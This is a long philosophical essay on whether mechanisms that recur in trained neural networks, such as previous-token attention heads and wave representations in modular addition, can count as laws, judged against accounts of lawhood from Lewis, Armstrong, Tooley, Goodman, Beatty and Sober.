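# Can there be lawlike generalisations about learned neural network mechanisms?

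## Trained networks and the claim that their mechanisms recur

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. People write the learning procedure but not the method the network arrives at, so anyone who wants to know that method has to examine the trained network. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these methods. Its researchers have examined fairly few networks closely, but they often find similar parts in different ones, such as much the same detectors in networks that classify photographs and much the same components in networks that write text. These repetitions may be lawlike, so that they support claims about networks that nobody has examined or even trained, or they may be accidents of the designs, data and random choices that people have used so far.

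### Networks and training

The building block of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. A common choice for f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use heavily, has about 124 million weights and biases.

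Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. A language model has to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token makes a loss of 0.69; a probability of 0.01 makes a loss of 4.6. The training program then works out the gradient of the loss, which shows for every single weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

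θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss and η for the step size. The program repeats this update many thousands of times. No one specifies an intermediate computation, such as "find the verb first".

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the components of a training run: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and an update rule with its random starting weights. They stress that researchers can record every weight and activation at every step. The outcome is hard to predict because of how the components interact.

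A network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its units and layers, determines which parts exist and which computations are possible. The data and the objective determine which of those computations reduce the loss. The seed, a number that fixes the random choices of the run, determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so it can affect which of many good solutions the run reaches. Architecture, data, objective and optimiser (the exact update rule) together make up the training regime. One regime therefore allows a population of networks, one for each seed. For most models, the public can study only one member of that population, a difficulty that Trott (2025) acknowledges in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

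### Transformers and attention heads

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Blocks of ordinary units work on each position separately, and attention heads move information from one position to another.

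For each position in the text, a head gives a score to that position and to each earlier one. The scores are never negative and add up to 1. The head then averages information from those positions, weighted by the scores, and adds the result to the residual stream. If a head regularly gives nearly all of its score to the token just before, researchers say it attends to, or looks at, the previous token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, 144 in all, and people refer to a head by its layer and its index within the layer, for example layer 5, head 7.

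### Features, circuits and mechanisms

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of units). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors, which are units in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds to one orientation of the curve, and together they cover all orientations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature's activation to vary with some property of the input and also to have a causal effect, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the network does.

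A circuit is a set of connected components that computes something from features. For example, a unit deeper in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its strongest inputs come from features in the layers before it, and its weights make it respond when windows appear in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues could tell this from the weights.

A mechanism is an organised set of parts inside a trained network that together carry out a computation, and it is usually described as a circuit. The best-known mechanism in language models is induction, which continues a sequence that has occurred before and requires two attention heads working together. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and, a page later, has the word "Ada" again. At "Quill", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and records that it was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head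 in a later layer attends to "Quill", because that position is marked as preceded by "Ada", and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

### The universality hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features. They trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied only the random starting weights. All four reached similar accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but this did not show whether they had learned the same features.

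Li and colleagues correlated the activations of each unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another network, and paired up the best matches. They could not pair units by their position in the layer, because reordering a layer's units along with their weights produces an equivalent network. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. They concluded that networks of this design learn some features reliably, while other features appear in one network and have no single-unit counterpart in another.

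Five years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made this into a general hypothesis. They put forward three "speculative claims" about neural networks: that features are their basic units, that features connect into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called the third claim universality. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have lasted, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim can be worth stating even if it turns out to be false.

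Olah and colleagues based their case for universality partly on the widely accepted observation that the first layer of a network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which are simple detectors of stripes and edges. They asked why later layers should be different. They had seen curve detectors in several well-known image networks, but they called this evidence "anecdotal" and did not know whether a few low-level visual features were typical or exceptional in recurring across networks. They also recognised that comparisons between features could mislead, because a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies are active on many of the same pictures but are different features. They wanted a demonstration, which nobody had at the time, that the same features form in many models and are connected by the same pattern of weights.

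*Zoom In* describes three possible outcomes. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and expect to find its entries in every new model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models, study each from scratch, and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this case to a biology in which every species has cells with its own organelles and proteins, so that researchers could still study cells, but only one species at a time. In the intermediate case, some lessons would carry over to new models and researchers would have to learn others again.

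Whether findings from one model can be carried to the next depends on whether mechanisms recur across networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, point out that this also determines how much of the present understanding will still be useful when people have moved on to other models. Barez and colleagues separate two cases. If networks converge on the same internal representations, detailed findings and the tools built on them should transfer fairly readily. If networks share only their algorithms and encode them differently, even a complete account of one model may fail for another. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the bleakest assessment, that without universality there would be little hope of finding common patterns across random initialisations, architectures and datasets, and the prospects for interpreting large models would be "dire".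 The problem also affects people who are more interested in the data than in the network. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, imagine a model trained on records of a disease. A circuit in it that seems to explain the diagnosis may reveal nothing about the disease if training with another random seed produces a different circuit.

The question is still open. Simon and colleagues list it among ten open problems for a theory of deep learning, and ask how wide a range of training regimes leads networks to learn similar representations. One difficulty is that the hypothesis does not specify what to measure; *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes it as a useful heuristic without an "operational specification". Another is that most of the literature, according to *What, Where, and How* (2026), treats universality as a single yes-or-no question.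 One kind of regularity could hold across networks without the others doing so.

### Four candidate generalisations

It is more useful, then, to take several definite claims and test each of them separately. Four will serve:

1. Language models trained on ordinary text form attention heads that look at the previous token.
2. Networks trained on modular addition represent numbers by sine and cosine waves.
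3. More capable models represent inputs more alike.
4. A head with a given index in a given layer does a given job.

The claim about previous-token heads concerns one simple component, which performs the first of the two steps in induction. The claim covers any language model trained on ordinary text.

Modular addition is addition with a remainder, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A network for this task takes two whole numbers below some fixed p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. The second candidate is that such a network represents a number n through quantities like cos(2πkn/p) and sin(2πkn/p) for a few whole numbers k, in effect placing the numbers around a circle. This claim is far more specific than the one about previous-token heads, and it covers only a toy task.

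The third candidate is a proposed trend in which models represent inputs more similarly to one another as they get better. Roughly, two models represent inputs similarly if inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. The best-known version is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that models approach a shared representation of reality as they grow.

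The claim about head indices is on the list as a control. Any account of laws that let it through would be too lax, because it is accidental by construction, and one can show this without examining a single network. Barez and colleagues write the output of an attention layer as a plain sum over its heads:

Attn(h) = Δh¹ + Δh² + … + Δhᴺ

The outputs of the attention heads in a layer are summed, so exchanging all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 in the same layer leaves the residual stream and every output of the model unchanged. Standard training does not favour any order of the heads either, because their starting weights all come from the same random distribution and the update rule treats them alike. So for every random start from which head 3 learns a certain function, there is an equally probable start, with the two heads exchanged, from which head 7 learns it. If exactly one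 head in a layer of 12 learns the function, each index has a one in twelve chance of being that head's.

The argument applies only to a head's index within its layer. Layers act one after another, so exchanging two layers changes what the network computes, and a claim that some kind of head forms at a certain depth could in principle be a law. Some designs also restrict which heads can be exchanged. In grouped-query attention, which Meta's Llama 3 uses, several heads share part of their weights, so two heads within a group or two whole groups can be exchanged, but not two single heads from different groups. Even so, a head with a given function is equally likely to appear at any index. Trott allows for exceptions, such as a transformer with built-in spatial organisation, but for the standard architecture he likewise sees no intrinsic reason why a given index should have a given function.

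Even so, a claim about a specific head can be true of every network in a sample. Developers often make variants of a model by training copies of it further, and each copy starts with its heads in the same places. Someone who examined only such copies could well find layer 5, head 7 doing the same job in each, but would have no reason to expect this in a network trained from a new seed.

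## What separates a law from an accidental regularity

A claim about head indices can be true of every network in a sample and still give no reason to expect the same of a new network. Philosophers of science have discussed this kind of failure for decades, mostly with examples from physics. The standard pair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* discusses, is about solid spheres of metal:

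- Every sphere of gold measures under a mile across.
- Every sphere of uranium measures under a mile across.

The sentences "Every gold sphere is less than a mile wide" and "Every uranium sphere is less than a mile wide" have the same form, and both are true as far as anyone knows. The gold sentence is an accident, since it is true only because nobody has put enough gold together to make a larger sphere. The uranium sentence is arguably a law, because uranium has a critical mass and a sphere of it would blow up long before it was a mile wide.

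The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of the coins in his pocket on VE Day, in May 1945. Even if all of them were silver, that gives no reason to think that a copper penny would have been silver if he had put it in his pocket that day. "All copper conducts electricity" is different, because a piece of copper that is never connected to a battery would still have conducted a current if somebody had connected it.

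### Four marks of a law

Philosophers have traditionally identified laws by four marks. A law is true. It is general, in that it covers everything of some kind and mentions no particular person, place or time. It supports counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. Its predicates are projectible, meaning that observed instances give reason to expect further ones.

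Many philosophers have tried to define laws using only the first two marks. Dretske (1977) remarks in *Laws of Nature* that very few empiricists have resisted equating laws with some class of universal truths. Hildebrand's *Laws of Nature* sets out a simple version, the naive regularity theory, which requires a law to be universal, true, contingent (not settled by logic and mathematics alone), and free of reference to particular things. The contingency condition excludes some statements about networks. For example, the interchangeability of heads within a layer follows from the layer's arithmetic, so it is a theorem and not a candidate for a law.

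The naive theory correctly excludes the sentence about the coins, because it mentions one man's pocket on one day. But it wrongly admits the sentence about gold spheres, which meets all four conditions. It also excludes a sentence that seems to state a law. In *The Nature of Laws*, Tooley (1977) imagines a man called Smith whose garden only ever contains one kind of fruit, apples. An orange turns into an elephant when someone tries to carry it in, an irresistible force keeps pears out, and cherry trees in the garden bear apples or nothing. It would seem to be a law there that all the fruit in Smith's garden are apples, even though that sentence mentions Smith.

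A ban on names is also easy to get around. Tooley points out that Smith's garden may have a complicated combination of general properties, P, that no other garden shares. A sentence about "any garden with property P" would then cover only Smith's garden without naming Smith. Similarly, "any network whose weights lie close to the following 124 million numbers" is a general description, but if the numbers are the weights of GPT-2 small, it covers only GPT-2 small and slightly altered copies of it.

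Tooley also imagines a law that things with property P have property Q with a probability of 0.999999999, in a world where very few things ever have P. Every one of them will almost certainly have Q. "Everything with P has Q" is then true and general, but it is not a law, because the law is the statement about the probability. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem because they often study a few dozen networks or fewer. If a mechanism forms in 99% of training runs, there is about an 82% chance that it will form in all of 20 runs, so finding it in all 20 networks is poor evidence for a law without exceptions.

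The counterfactual test classifies the spheres and the coins correctly. If someone had piled up enough gold, there would have been a mile-wide gold sphere, but piling up uranium could never have produced a uranium one. However, the test seems circular as a definition of a law. Tooley argues that working out what would have happened requires holding the laws fixed, and therefore already knowing which statements are laws. The test is still useful for recognising laws, but it doesn't explain what makes them laws.

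Projectibility does not separate the spheres as neatly as the counterfactual test does. It is quite safe to predict that the next gold sphere will be less than a mile across, because of what people can afford and want to do with gold, but the prediction would fail if those things changed. Many regularities about networks could be like this. Very probably, every widely used large language model has had some English in its training data and the next one will too, but a developer could leave it out. Likewise, a mechanism could appear in the next ten models only because their developers keep using the same sort of text.

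### Goodman's riddle

Goodman showed a deeper problem with projectibility by defining the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and observed before some future date t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two generalisations disagree about emeralds first observed after t.

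We can make up a predicate like Goodman's for neural networks. A language model is *backish* if it is released before 1 January 2030 and has a head that attends to the previous token, or if it is released on or after that date and has no such head. Every model in which researchers have found such a head is backish. "All language models are backish" therefore has the same confirming instances as "all language models have a previous-token head", but it implies that models released from 2030 onward will have no such head.

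The definition of "backish" mentions a date, but Goodman answered the same complaint about "grue" by arguing that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Let a model be *blankish* if its developer releases it before 2030 and it has no previous-token head, or releases it later and it has one. Someone who grew up with "backish" and "blankish" could define having a previous-token head as being backish and released before 2030, or blankish and released later. In that vocabulary, the definition of the ordinary property is the one that mentions a date. Goodman concluded that the form of a sentence cannot show whether its predicates are projectible. He thought projectibility depends on entrenchment, the record of successful predictions that people have made with a predicate. Interpretability has little entrenchment to draw on, since much of its vocabulary is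 less than ten years old.

The symmetry between the two vocabularies may be less damaging than it looks. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2003) argues that in ordinary cases an account of induction can use facts that distinguish the two descriptions. For networks, one fairly good fact of this kind is that the release date is not part of the training regime or the seed, so it can make a difference only if one of these changes with it. This assumes that computers will keep running the same program in the same way after 2030, which is itself a projection. But the remaining doubt is about arithmetic and hardware rather than networks, and nobody has a special reason to doubt those.

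Some predicates that people actually use depend on a date, as the invented predicate "backish" does. "Frontier model" and "current language model" apply to different systems every year, so a generalisation about frontier models that was true in 2023 could be false in 2026 even if no network had changed.

### The best system account

On one account, the laws are the generalisations that belong to every true deductive system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. John Stuart Mill suggested this idea, Frank Ramsey took it up in the 1920s, and David Lewis gave it its standard form. A deductive system is a set of axioms with everything that follows from them, and someone who knew every particular fact about the world could try to organise that knowledge into one. *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System* (Demarest and Wilhelm, 2026) explains strength as the range of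 possibilities that a system rules out, and simplicity as having few basic axioms. Making a system stronger tends to make it less simple. A list of every fact would be as strong as possible but far too complicated, while "2 + 2 = 4" on its own is simple but rules out nothing about the world.

On this account, the uranium sentence is a law because it follows from quantum theory together with facts about uranium, and quantum theory probably belongs to the best system. The gold sentence would need its own axiom, which would complicate the system and rule out little of interest. Lewis can also explain why only some statements without instances are laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Newton's first law, about bodies on which no force acts, with the statement that all plaid pandas weigh five pounds. Neither such bodies nor such pandas exist, but only Newton's law has a place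 in a good system. The account is also attractive because it needs only the particular facts and a way of summarising them. Philosophers call views of this kind Humean, after David Hume.

The most serious difficulty is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Lewis noted that for any system S, we can define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S holds. "Everything is F" is then a single short axiom that entails every truth in S, and it would beat all the real candidates. Lewis replied that systems may compete only if their basic predicates refer to "perfectly natural" properties, the fundamental ones, probably including mass and charge.

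Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, object that nobody could find out whether a property is perfectly natural. Two worlds could have the same best summary in the same words, and differ only in whether those words refer to natural properties. Even someone who had seen the whole of history could not tell which of the two worlds they were in, and so could not tell what the laws were. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, think the trick with F is less dangerous than Lewis feared and can be answered without natural properties.

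Another worry is that some facts are simple to state and very informative but don't seem to be laws. The planets of the solar system all move in roughly the same plane, and a candidate system of laws could gain a good deal of strength by including this fact, although it is a result of how the solar system began. This worry is more pressing for networks. A short statement about which texts developers like to use would add a great deal of information about the resulting networks, but it would describe developers' habits.

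### Laws as relations between universals

In the late 1970s, Dretske, Tooley and David Armstrong independently proposed that a law is more than a regularity. On their view, the law that Fs are Gs is a relation of necessitation between the universals F-ness and G-ness, which Armstrong wrote as N(F,G). A universal is a property or relation that many things can share, such as being copper. The necessitation relation is contingent, so the laws could have been different, but wherever it holds, every F is G. On this view, being uranium, unlike being gold, necessitates being less than a mile across.

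Tooley argued for this by imagining a world with ten types of fundamental particle. The types can be paired in 55 ways, counting each type with itself, and physicists there have found a separate law for every pair except X and Y. Because of how the particles started out, an X and a Y can never meet. It seems reasonable to believe that there is some law about what would happen if they did. But no event in that world's history could determine which law it is, so Tooley concluded that a fact about the universals must determine it.

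Humeans reject the example. They hold that there is no further fact about X and Y, and that anyone who finds one obvious has already assumed that laws are more than summaries. The same dispute arises in practice over training regimes that nobody will ever run. If laws are relations between universals, there can be a fact about which mechanisms would form under such a regime, whatever happens in the regimes that people do run. A Humean has to derive the answer from the best summary of actual events.

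Lewis made the best-known objection to the universals view. He could not see why a relation between F-ness and G-ness should guarantee anything about individual things. Calling the relation "necessitation" does not give it that power, he wrote, any more than a man can have mighty biceps "just by being called 'Armstrong'". Armstrong later replied that the relation is causation, holding between types of event instead of single events. Tooley had earlier defined the relation by its theoretical role, much as physicists define a neutrino, and argued that what is true of a universal will show in the things that have it. Neither reply has ended the argument, but if Armstrong is right that a law is a causal relation between types, experiments that change the cause are evidence about it.

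### Doing without laws

Some philosophers have concluded that there are no laws. In *Laws and symmetry*, van Fraassen (1991) argues that no metaphysical account of laws can succeed and that the idea of a law is a poor guide to science. He holds that scientists build models to represent the phenomena, and that symmetry and invariance play the role that philosophers assign to laws. Ronald Giere came to a similar view because he thought that most of the statements people call laws are not true.

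The main difficulty for this position is justifying prediction. Armstrong, appealing to Hume, argues that laws matter outside metaphysics because people need some basis for inferring the unobserved from the observed. If there are only regularities so far, it is unclear why they should continue. Van Fraassen can answer that laws do not solve this problem either, because their defenders have not explained how anyone could rationally come to believe in them. This seems right as far as it goes, since someone who doubts that a mechanism will recur will hardly be reassured by being told that it recurs by law, unless there is separate evidence for the law.

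### Laws relative to a vocabulary

Sciences such as ecology and economics do not deal in fundamental properties. Callender and Cohen use the example of Malthus's law of population growth:

P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ

P₀ is the initial population, say of rabbits, r is the growth rate and t is the time. The formula supports counterfactuals, and ecologists rely on it to predict and explain. On Lewis's account, however, it cannot be an axiom, because "rabbit" does not refer to a perfectly natural property. Translating the formula into the language of particles would make it enormously long.

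Callender and Cohen therefore drop the natural properties and let scientists in each field choose their own basic predicates, a view they call the "better best system". A true generalisation is a law relative to a set of kinds K if it appears in all the systems written in terms of K that best balance strength and simplicity. The laws of ecology are those of the best ecological system, and nobody has to derive them from physics. The predicate F causes no problem, because "everything is F" would be a law only relative to a vocabulary that no scientist cares about.

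This makes lawhood depend partly on human interests, which raises the worry that anything could be a law in a suitable vocabulary. In *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws*, Schrenk (2014), who developed much the same account independently, admits that some relativity remains. But he points out that people choose only the vocabulary, while nature determines which patterns it picks out. Some vocabularies fit the world so badly that no system written in them is clearly better than its rivals.

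### Other things being equal

Generalisations in ecology and economics nearly always have exceptions. Economists hold that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price rises, but this may not happen if a government fixes the price. To allow for such cases, people add the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) contrasts these laws with those of physics, which philosophers have usually taken to be true and universal.

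The phrase "other things being equal" creates a dilemma named after the philosopher Marc Lange. The law of demand is false without the phrase, since one exception refutes a universal statement, but may become trivial with it. "Prices rise, unless something interferes" seems to amount to "prices rise, unless they don't". The claim that "language models form previous-token heads, other things being equal" could become trivial in the same way. If every model without such a head counts as a case of interference, no observation could refute the claim.

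Backmann and Reutlinger (2014), in *Better Best Systems*, argue that the better best system account is at most an incomplete theory of laws in the special sciences, because it does not resolve this dilemma. Laws must be true to enter a best system, and Lange questions whether generalisations in these sciences are both true and informative. Backmann and Reutlinger consider two repairs.

Schrenk proposes the first repair, listing the exceptions by name. "Tigers have black and orange stripes, other things being equal" is then short for a statement that excludes each albino tiger individually. No biologist could complete the list, but an all-knowing being could, and Schrenk is concerned with what makes the law true. Backmann and Reutlinger accept that the resulting statement is neither false nor trivial, but they object that a list does not explain what makes an albino tiger an exception.

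The second repair, from Jerry Fodor, adds the missing conditions to the law, so that it reads "all Fs in conditions C are Gs". Backmann and Reutlinger object that the conditions often belong to another science. For example, an earthquake can upset a market, but "earthquake" is not a term of economics. If economists import the terms of physics, physical laws enter the same system and make the economic laws look either redundant or needlessly complicated. Callender and Cohen had given each science its own system partly to avoid this.

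Both repairs look different when the subject is trained networks. Suppose someone trains 1,000 language models that differ only in their seeds, and all but three form a previous-token head. One could list the three seeds as exceptions, or say that each run forms such a head with a probability of 0.997. Schrenk discusses this kind of choice and leaves it to the best system, which has to weigh the greater strength of the list against the greater simplicity of the probability. The probability is more useful for predicting the result of seed 1,001, because the list covers only the first 1,000.

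Fodor's repair is also easier to carry out for neural networks than in economics. Many of the conditions that would prevent a previous-token head from forming are facts about training, such as stopping the run after a hundred steps or using an architecture without attention. Researchers who study networks already have their own terms for these conditions. The worry about redundancy remains, because a complete record of one run's weights and updates would determine whatever mechanism that run produced. But such a record would be far longer than the statement that a head attends to the previous token, and on its own it would give no information about other runs.

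Backmann and Reutlinger also raise an objection about idealisation. The law of demand assumes perfect competition, which real markets hardly ever have. It is therefore either false of real markets, and cannot enter the best system, or true of almost nothing, and adds no strength to it. Deep learning theorems about networks of infinite width face the same problem, since nobody can build such networks. The four candidates avoid the objection because they are about networks that people train.

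### The four candidates under each account

Lewis, Armstrong, Tooley and the others had physics, ecology and economics in mind. None of them applied these accounts to the mechanisms of trained networks, so the verdicts in this table extrapolate from their views. The verdicts also assume that the evidence for the first three candidates holds up.

| Candidate | Lewis's best system | Relation between universals | Better best system |
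|---|---|---|---|
| Language models form previous-token heads | Not a law | A law if this kind of training causes such heads | A law of a science of networks |
| Networks trained on modular addition represent numbers by waves | Not a law | A law if training on the task causes this | Depends on how broad the science is |
| More capable models represent inputs more alike | Not a law | At most a by-product of laws, unless capability is the cause | A law if the trend is strong enough |
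| A head with a given index does a given job | Not a law | Not a law | Not a law |

On Lewis's original account, none of the four candidates is a law, because "attention head", "token" and "capable" do not refer to perfectly natural properties. At best, some of the candidates follow from physics together with an enormous number of facts about how people built and trained the networks. The account is not much help here, because it does not distinguish the generalisation about previous-token heads from the one about head indices. Van Fraassen would also deny that any of the four is a law, but he could still distinguish between them as guides to prediction. The argument against the fourth candidate is a symmetry argument of the kind he recommends, and it does not need the notion of a law.

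The claim about head indices fails on every account, but it can be made to look more lawlike in two ways. The first is to restrict it to copies of a single model. The restricted claim supports some counterfactuals, because if someone had made one more copy and trained it a little further, the head would very likely have kept its position and function. In this respect it resembles Smith's garden more than Goodman's pocket, though it still implies nothing about a network trained from a new seed. The second way is to renumber the heads. If a researcher defined "head 1" as the head that attends most to the previous token, "head 1 attends to the previous token" would be true in nearly every model. But it would be true because of the numbering, and it would no longer carry any information about where training places that function. Researchers who match components across networks by function run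 a similar risk.

If a few training runs fail to produce previous-token heads, the accounts disagree about whether "all language models form such heads" can be a law. On Tooley's view, the law would be a statement of probability, and the universal generalisation would not be a law even if it happened to be true of every model anyone ever trained. Callender and Cohen are more lenient, since they set no minimum strength and allow a generalisation with exceptions into the best system if it is simple enough.

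On the better best system account, whether the claim about waves in modular addition is a law depends on the choice of vocabulary. The claim would summarise a large share of the facts in a science of networks that do arithmetic. In a science of all neural networks, it would cover one artificial task and might not be worth including as an axiom, although it could still enter the system as a consequence of something broader. A defender of universals would ask only whether training on the task brings the waves about, regardless of the claim's scope.

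The sharpest disagreement is over the claim that more capable models represent inputs more alike. Larger networks and overlapping training data may make models both more capable and more similar. If so, capability does not necessitate similarity, and the trend is a side effect of other laws. The trend can still be a law under the better best system account if it is a simple and informative summary, but whether capability itself produces similarity matters for predicting what happens when a developer makes a model more capable by some new method.

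This candidate also has a rival rather like Goodman's. More capable models have mostly been later models, so "later models represent inputs more alike" fits many of the same cases. But we can test these two claims against each other now, whereas the choice between "backish" and its ordinary counterpart has to wait for a future date. A small, weak model trained today is late without being capable, so the two claims make different predictions about it.

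## Can the outcome of a training run be a matter of law?

Every trained network is the product of its own training history. Beatty (1995) argued in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that the products of evolution, which is also a historical process, have no laws of their own. If his argument also holds for networks, then previous-token heads, the waves networks use for modular addition and the growing similarity of models as they become more capable are at best widespread accidents, however many more cases researchers find.

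### An argument against laws of biology

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a videotape that would end differently each time someone replayed it. Beatty made this into an argument about generalisations:

1. Every generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry (or follows from them, given some initial conditions) or is distinctively biological.
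2. Distinctively biological generalisations describe outcomes of evolution.
3. Outcomes of evolution are contingent, meaning that nothing in nature makes them necessary.
4. A law has to be more than contingently true.

It follows that there are no distinctively biological laws. Organisms still obey the laws of physics, and the argument leaves those alone.

The Krebs cycle illustrates the first two premises. It is a series of eight chemical reactions that organisms use to get energy from food with the help of oxygen. It is a fact of chemistry that certain substances react in this way, given certain enzymes and temperatures. It is a different kind of fact that oxygen-using organisms process carbohydrates through these eight steps, because this depends on their having genes for the enzymes, and evolution determines how common those genes are. Hans Krebs, who established the steps, spent his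 later years trying to explain why they are so widespread, and argued that the alternatives yield less energy.

Mendel's first law is a harder case for anyone who wants laws of biology. Under this law, an organism with two versions of a gene passes each version to half of its eggs or sperm. But genes also influence how an organism makes eggs and sperm, and some of them bias the ratio, so the 50:50 rule itself evolved. The Hardy–Weinberg law, a basic principle of evolutionary theory about how common genes are in a population, follows from Mendel's rule, so Beatty concludes that it too describes an outcome of evolution.

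He distinguishes two senses in which such outcomes are contingent. In the weaker sense, the conditions that made a trait common can change, and the trait can then become rare. Exceptions already exist. Some organisms bypass two of the eight steps of the Krebs cycle, and many pairs of genes do not divide 50:50.

In the stronger sense, evolution can lead from the same starting point, under the same pressures, to different outcomes. This is partly because mutations occur by chance, whether or not they would be useful, so useful ones arise in a different order each time. It is also because different structures can do the same job, which Beatty calls functional equivalence. His example comes from Darwin, who thought that the orchids had descended from one species that needed insects to cross-fertilise it. The descendants had the same need and much the same insects to meet it, but some came to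 attract or trap the insects with one part of the flower and some with another.

Under the stronger sense, we cannot repair a generalisation by stating the circumstances that favour a trait and claiming that the trait evolves wherever they hold. According to Bergmann's rule, warm-blooded animals are larger in colder climates, and the usual explanation is that a large body has less surface for its size and so loses heat more slowly. But an animal can also keep warm with thicker fur or by burrowing, so the rule has many exceptions, and describing the cold more precisely would not remove them.

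### The same argument about networks

Neither Beatty nor the philosophers who answered him discussed neural networks, so applying his argument to them is an extrapolation. The first premise applies easily to neural networks. An attention head that gives its whole score to the preceding position copies information from that position. This follows from the arithmetic of attention, and corresponds to the chemistry of the Krebs cycle. The claim that language models form such heads is about what training produces, and corresponds to the claim that the cycle is widespread among organisms.

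A mechanism is contingent in the weaker sense if a change in the data, objective or architecture would remove it. This is surely true of previous-token heads. If someone randomly shuffled the words of every training text, word order would no longer help with prediction, so training would not favour a head that tracks it. Developers could also choose an architecture without attention, which would have no attention heads.

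The outcome of training would be contingent in the stronger sense if the same training regime led to different mechanisms with different seeds. The seed plays the role that chance mutation plays in evolution. Different mechanisms can perform the same function, since researchers have found more than one circuit for modular addition. Bali and colleagues investigated how much attention heads vary with the seed. If the variation is large, even a complete description of the training regime will not determine which mechanism a network ends up with.

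### Laws with the starting conditions built in

Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, accepts that a generalisation can owe its truth to a history but denies that this excludes laws. Suppose that some initial conditions, I, caused "if P then Q" to be true from a certain time on. For Mendel's rule, I would describe the ancestral population, the variants in it and how fit each was. Sober then considers a second statement:

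(L) If I obtains at one time, then "if P then Q" will hold thereafter.

"If P then Q" is contingent on I, but it does not follow that (L) is contingent on anything. Sober also has a reason to expect statements like (L) to be laws. The claim that evolution produced the 50:50 ratio is causal, and scientists who find a cause normally expect a non-contingent generalisation behind it. He grants that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe may have been right that "this caused that" does not strictly imply a law, so his argument rests on how scientists work and is not a proof.

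For networks, I is the training regime, and (L) becomes the conditional law that if training starts from these conditions, this mechanism forms with this probability. Sober says that his point still holds when (L) is probabilistic, which largely answers the worry raised by the stronger sense of contingency. If 90% of seeds lead to one circuit and 10% to another, that split is a stable fact about the regime, and no single run refutes it. Contingency does make the law less informative. A regime with fifty equally likely circuits would also have a true conditional law, but it would give each circuit a probability of only 2%.

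Beatty had already seen a difficulty with this approach, because Sober and Marc Ereshefsky had made a similar objection to his earlier work. If one keeps adding conditions until no exceptions remain, the conclusion may follow from the conditions by logic and mathematics alone, and he thinks laws must be empirical. One could instead specify an organism's genes, its environment and every reaction between them. He accepts that the result could be a law, but it would be a law of chemistry.

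This difficulty is even greater for networks, because a training run is a computation. Once the program, data and seed are given, the final weights follow by arithmetic, apart from small rounding differences between machines. "This regime with seed 1 produces a previous-token head" is then a mathematical truth about one calculation. The probability in a conditional law is a mathematical quantity too. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a definite share of them leads to such a head. But nobody can work out that share by reasoning alone, so people have to estimate it by running the program with a sample of seeds, as they would for an empirical question.

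Sober answers that a law need not be empirical. His example is Fisher's fundamental theorem, which states that the fitness of a population increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Properly spelled out, the theorem is a mathematical truth, yet it is general, supports counterfactuals and describes causes. He separates the question of whether a process is lawful from the question of how people come to know its laws. To avoid counting "bachelors are unmarried" as a law, he requires what he calls a process law, which describes how systems of a certain kind develop through time, whatever the date. The update rule for a network's weights fits this description very well.

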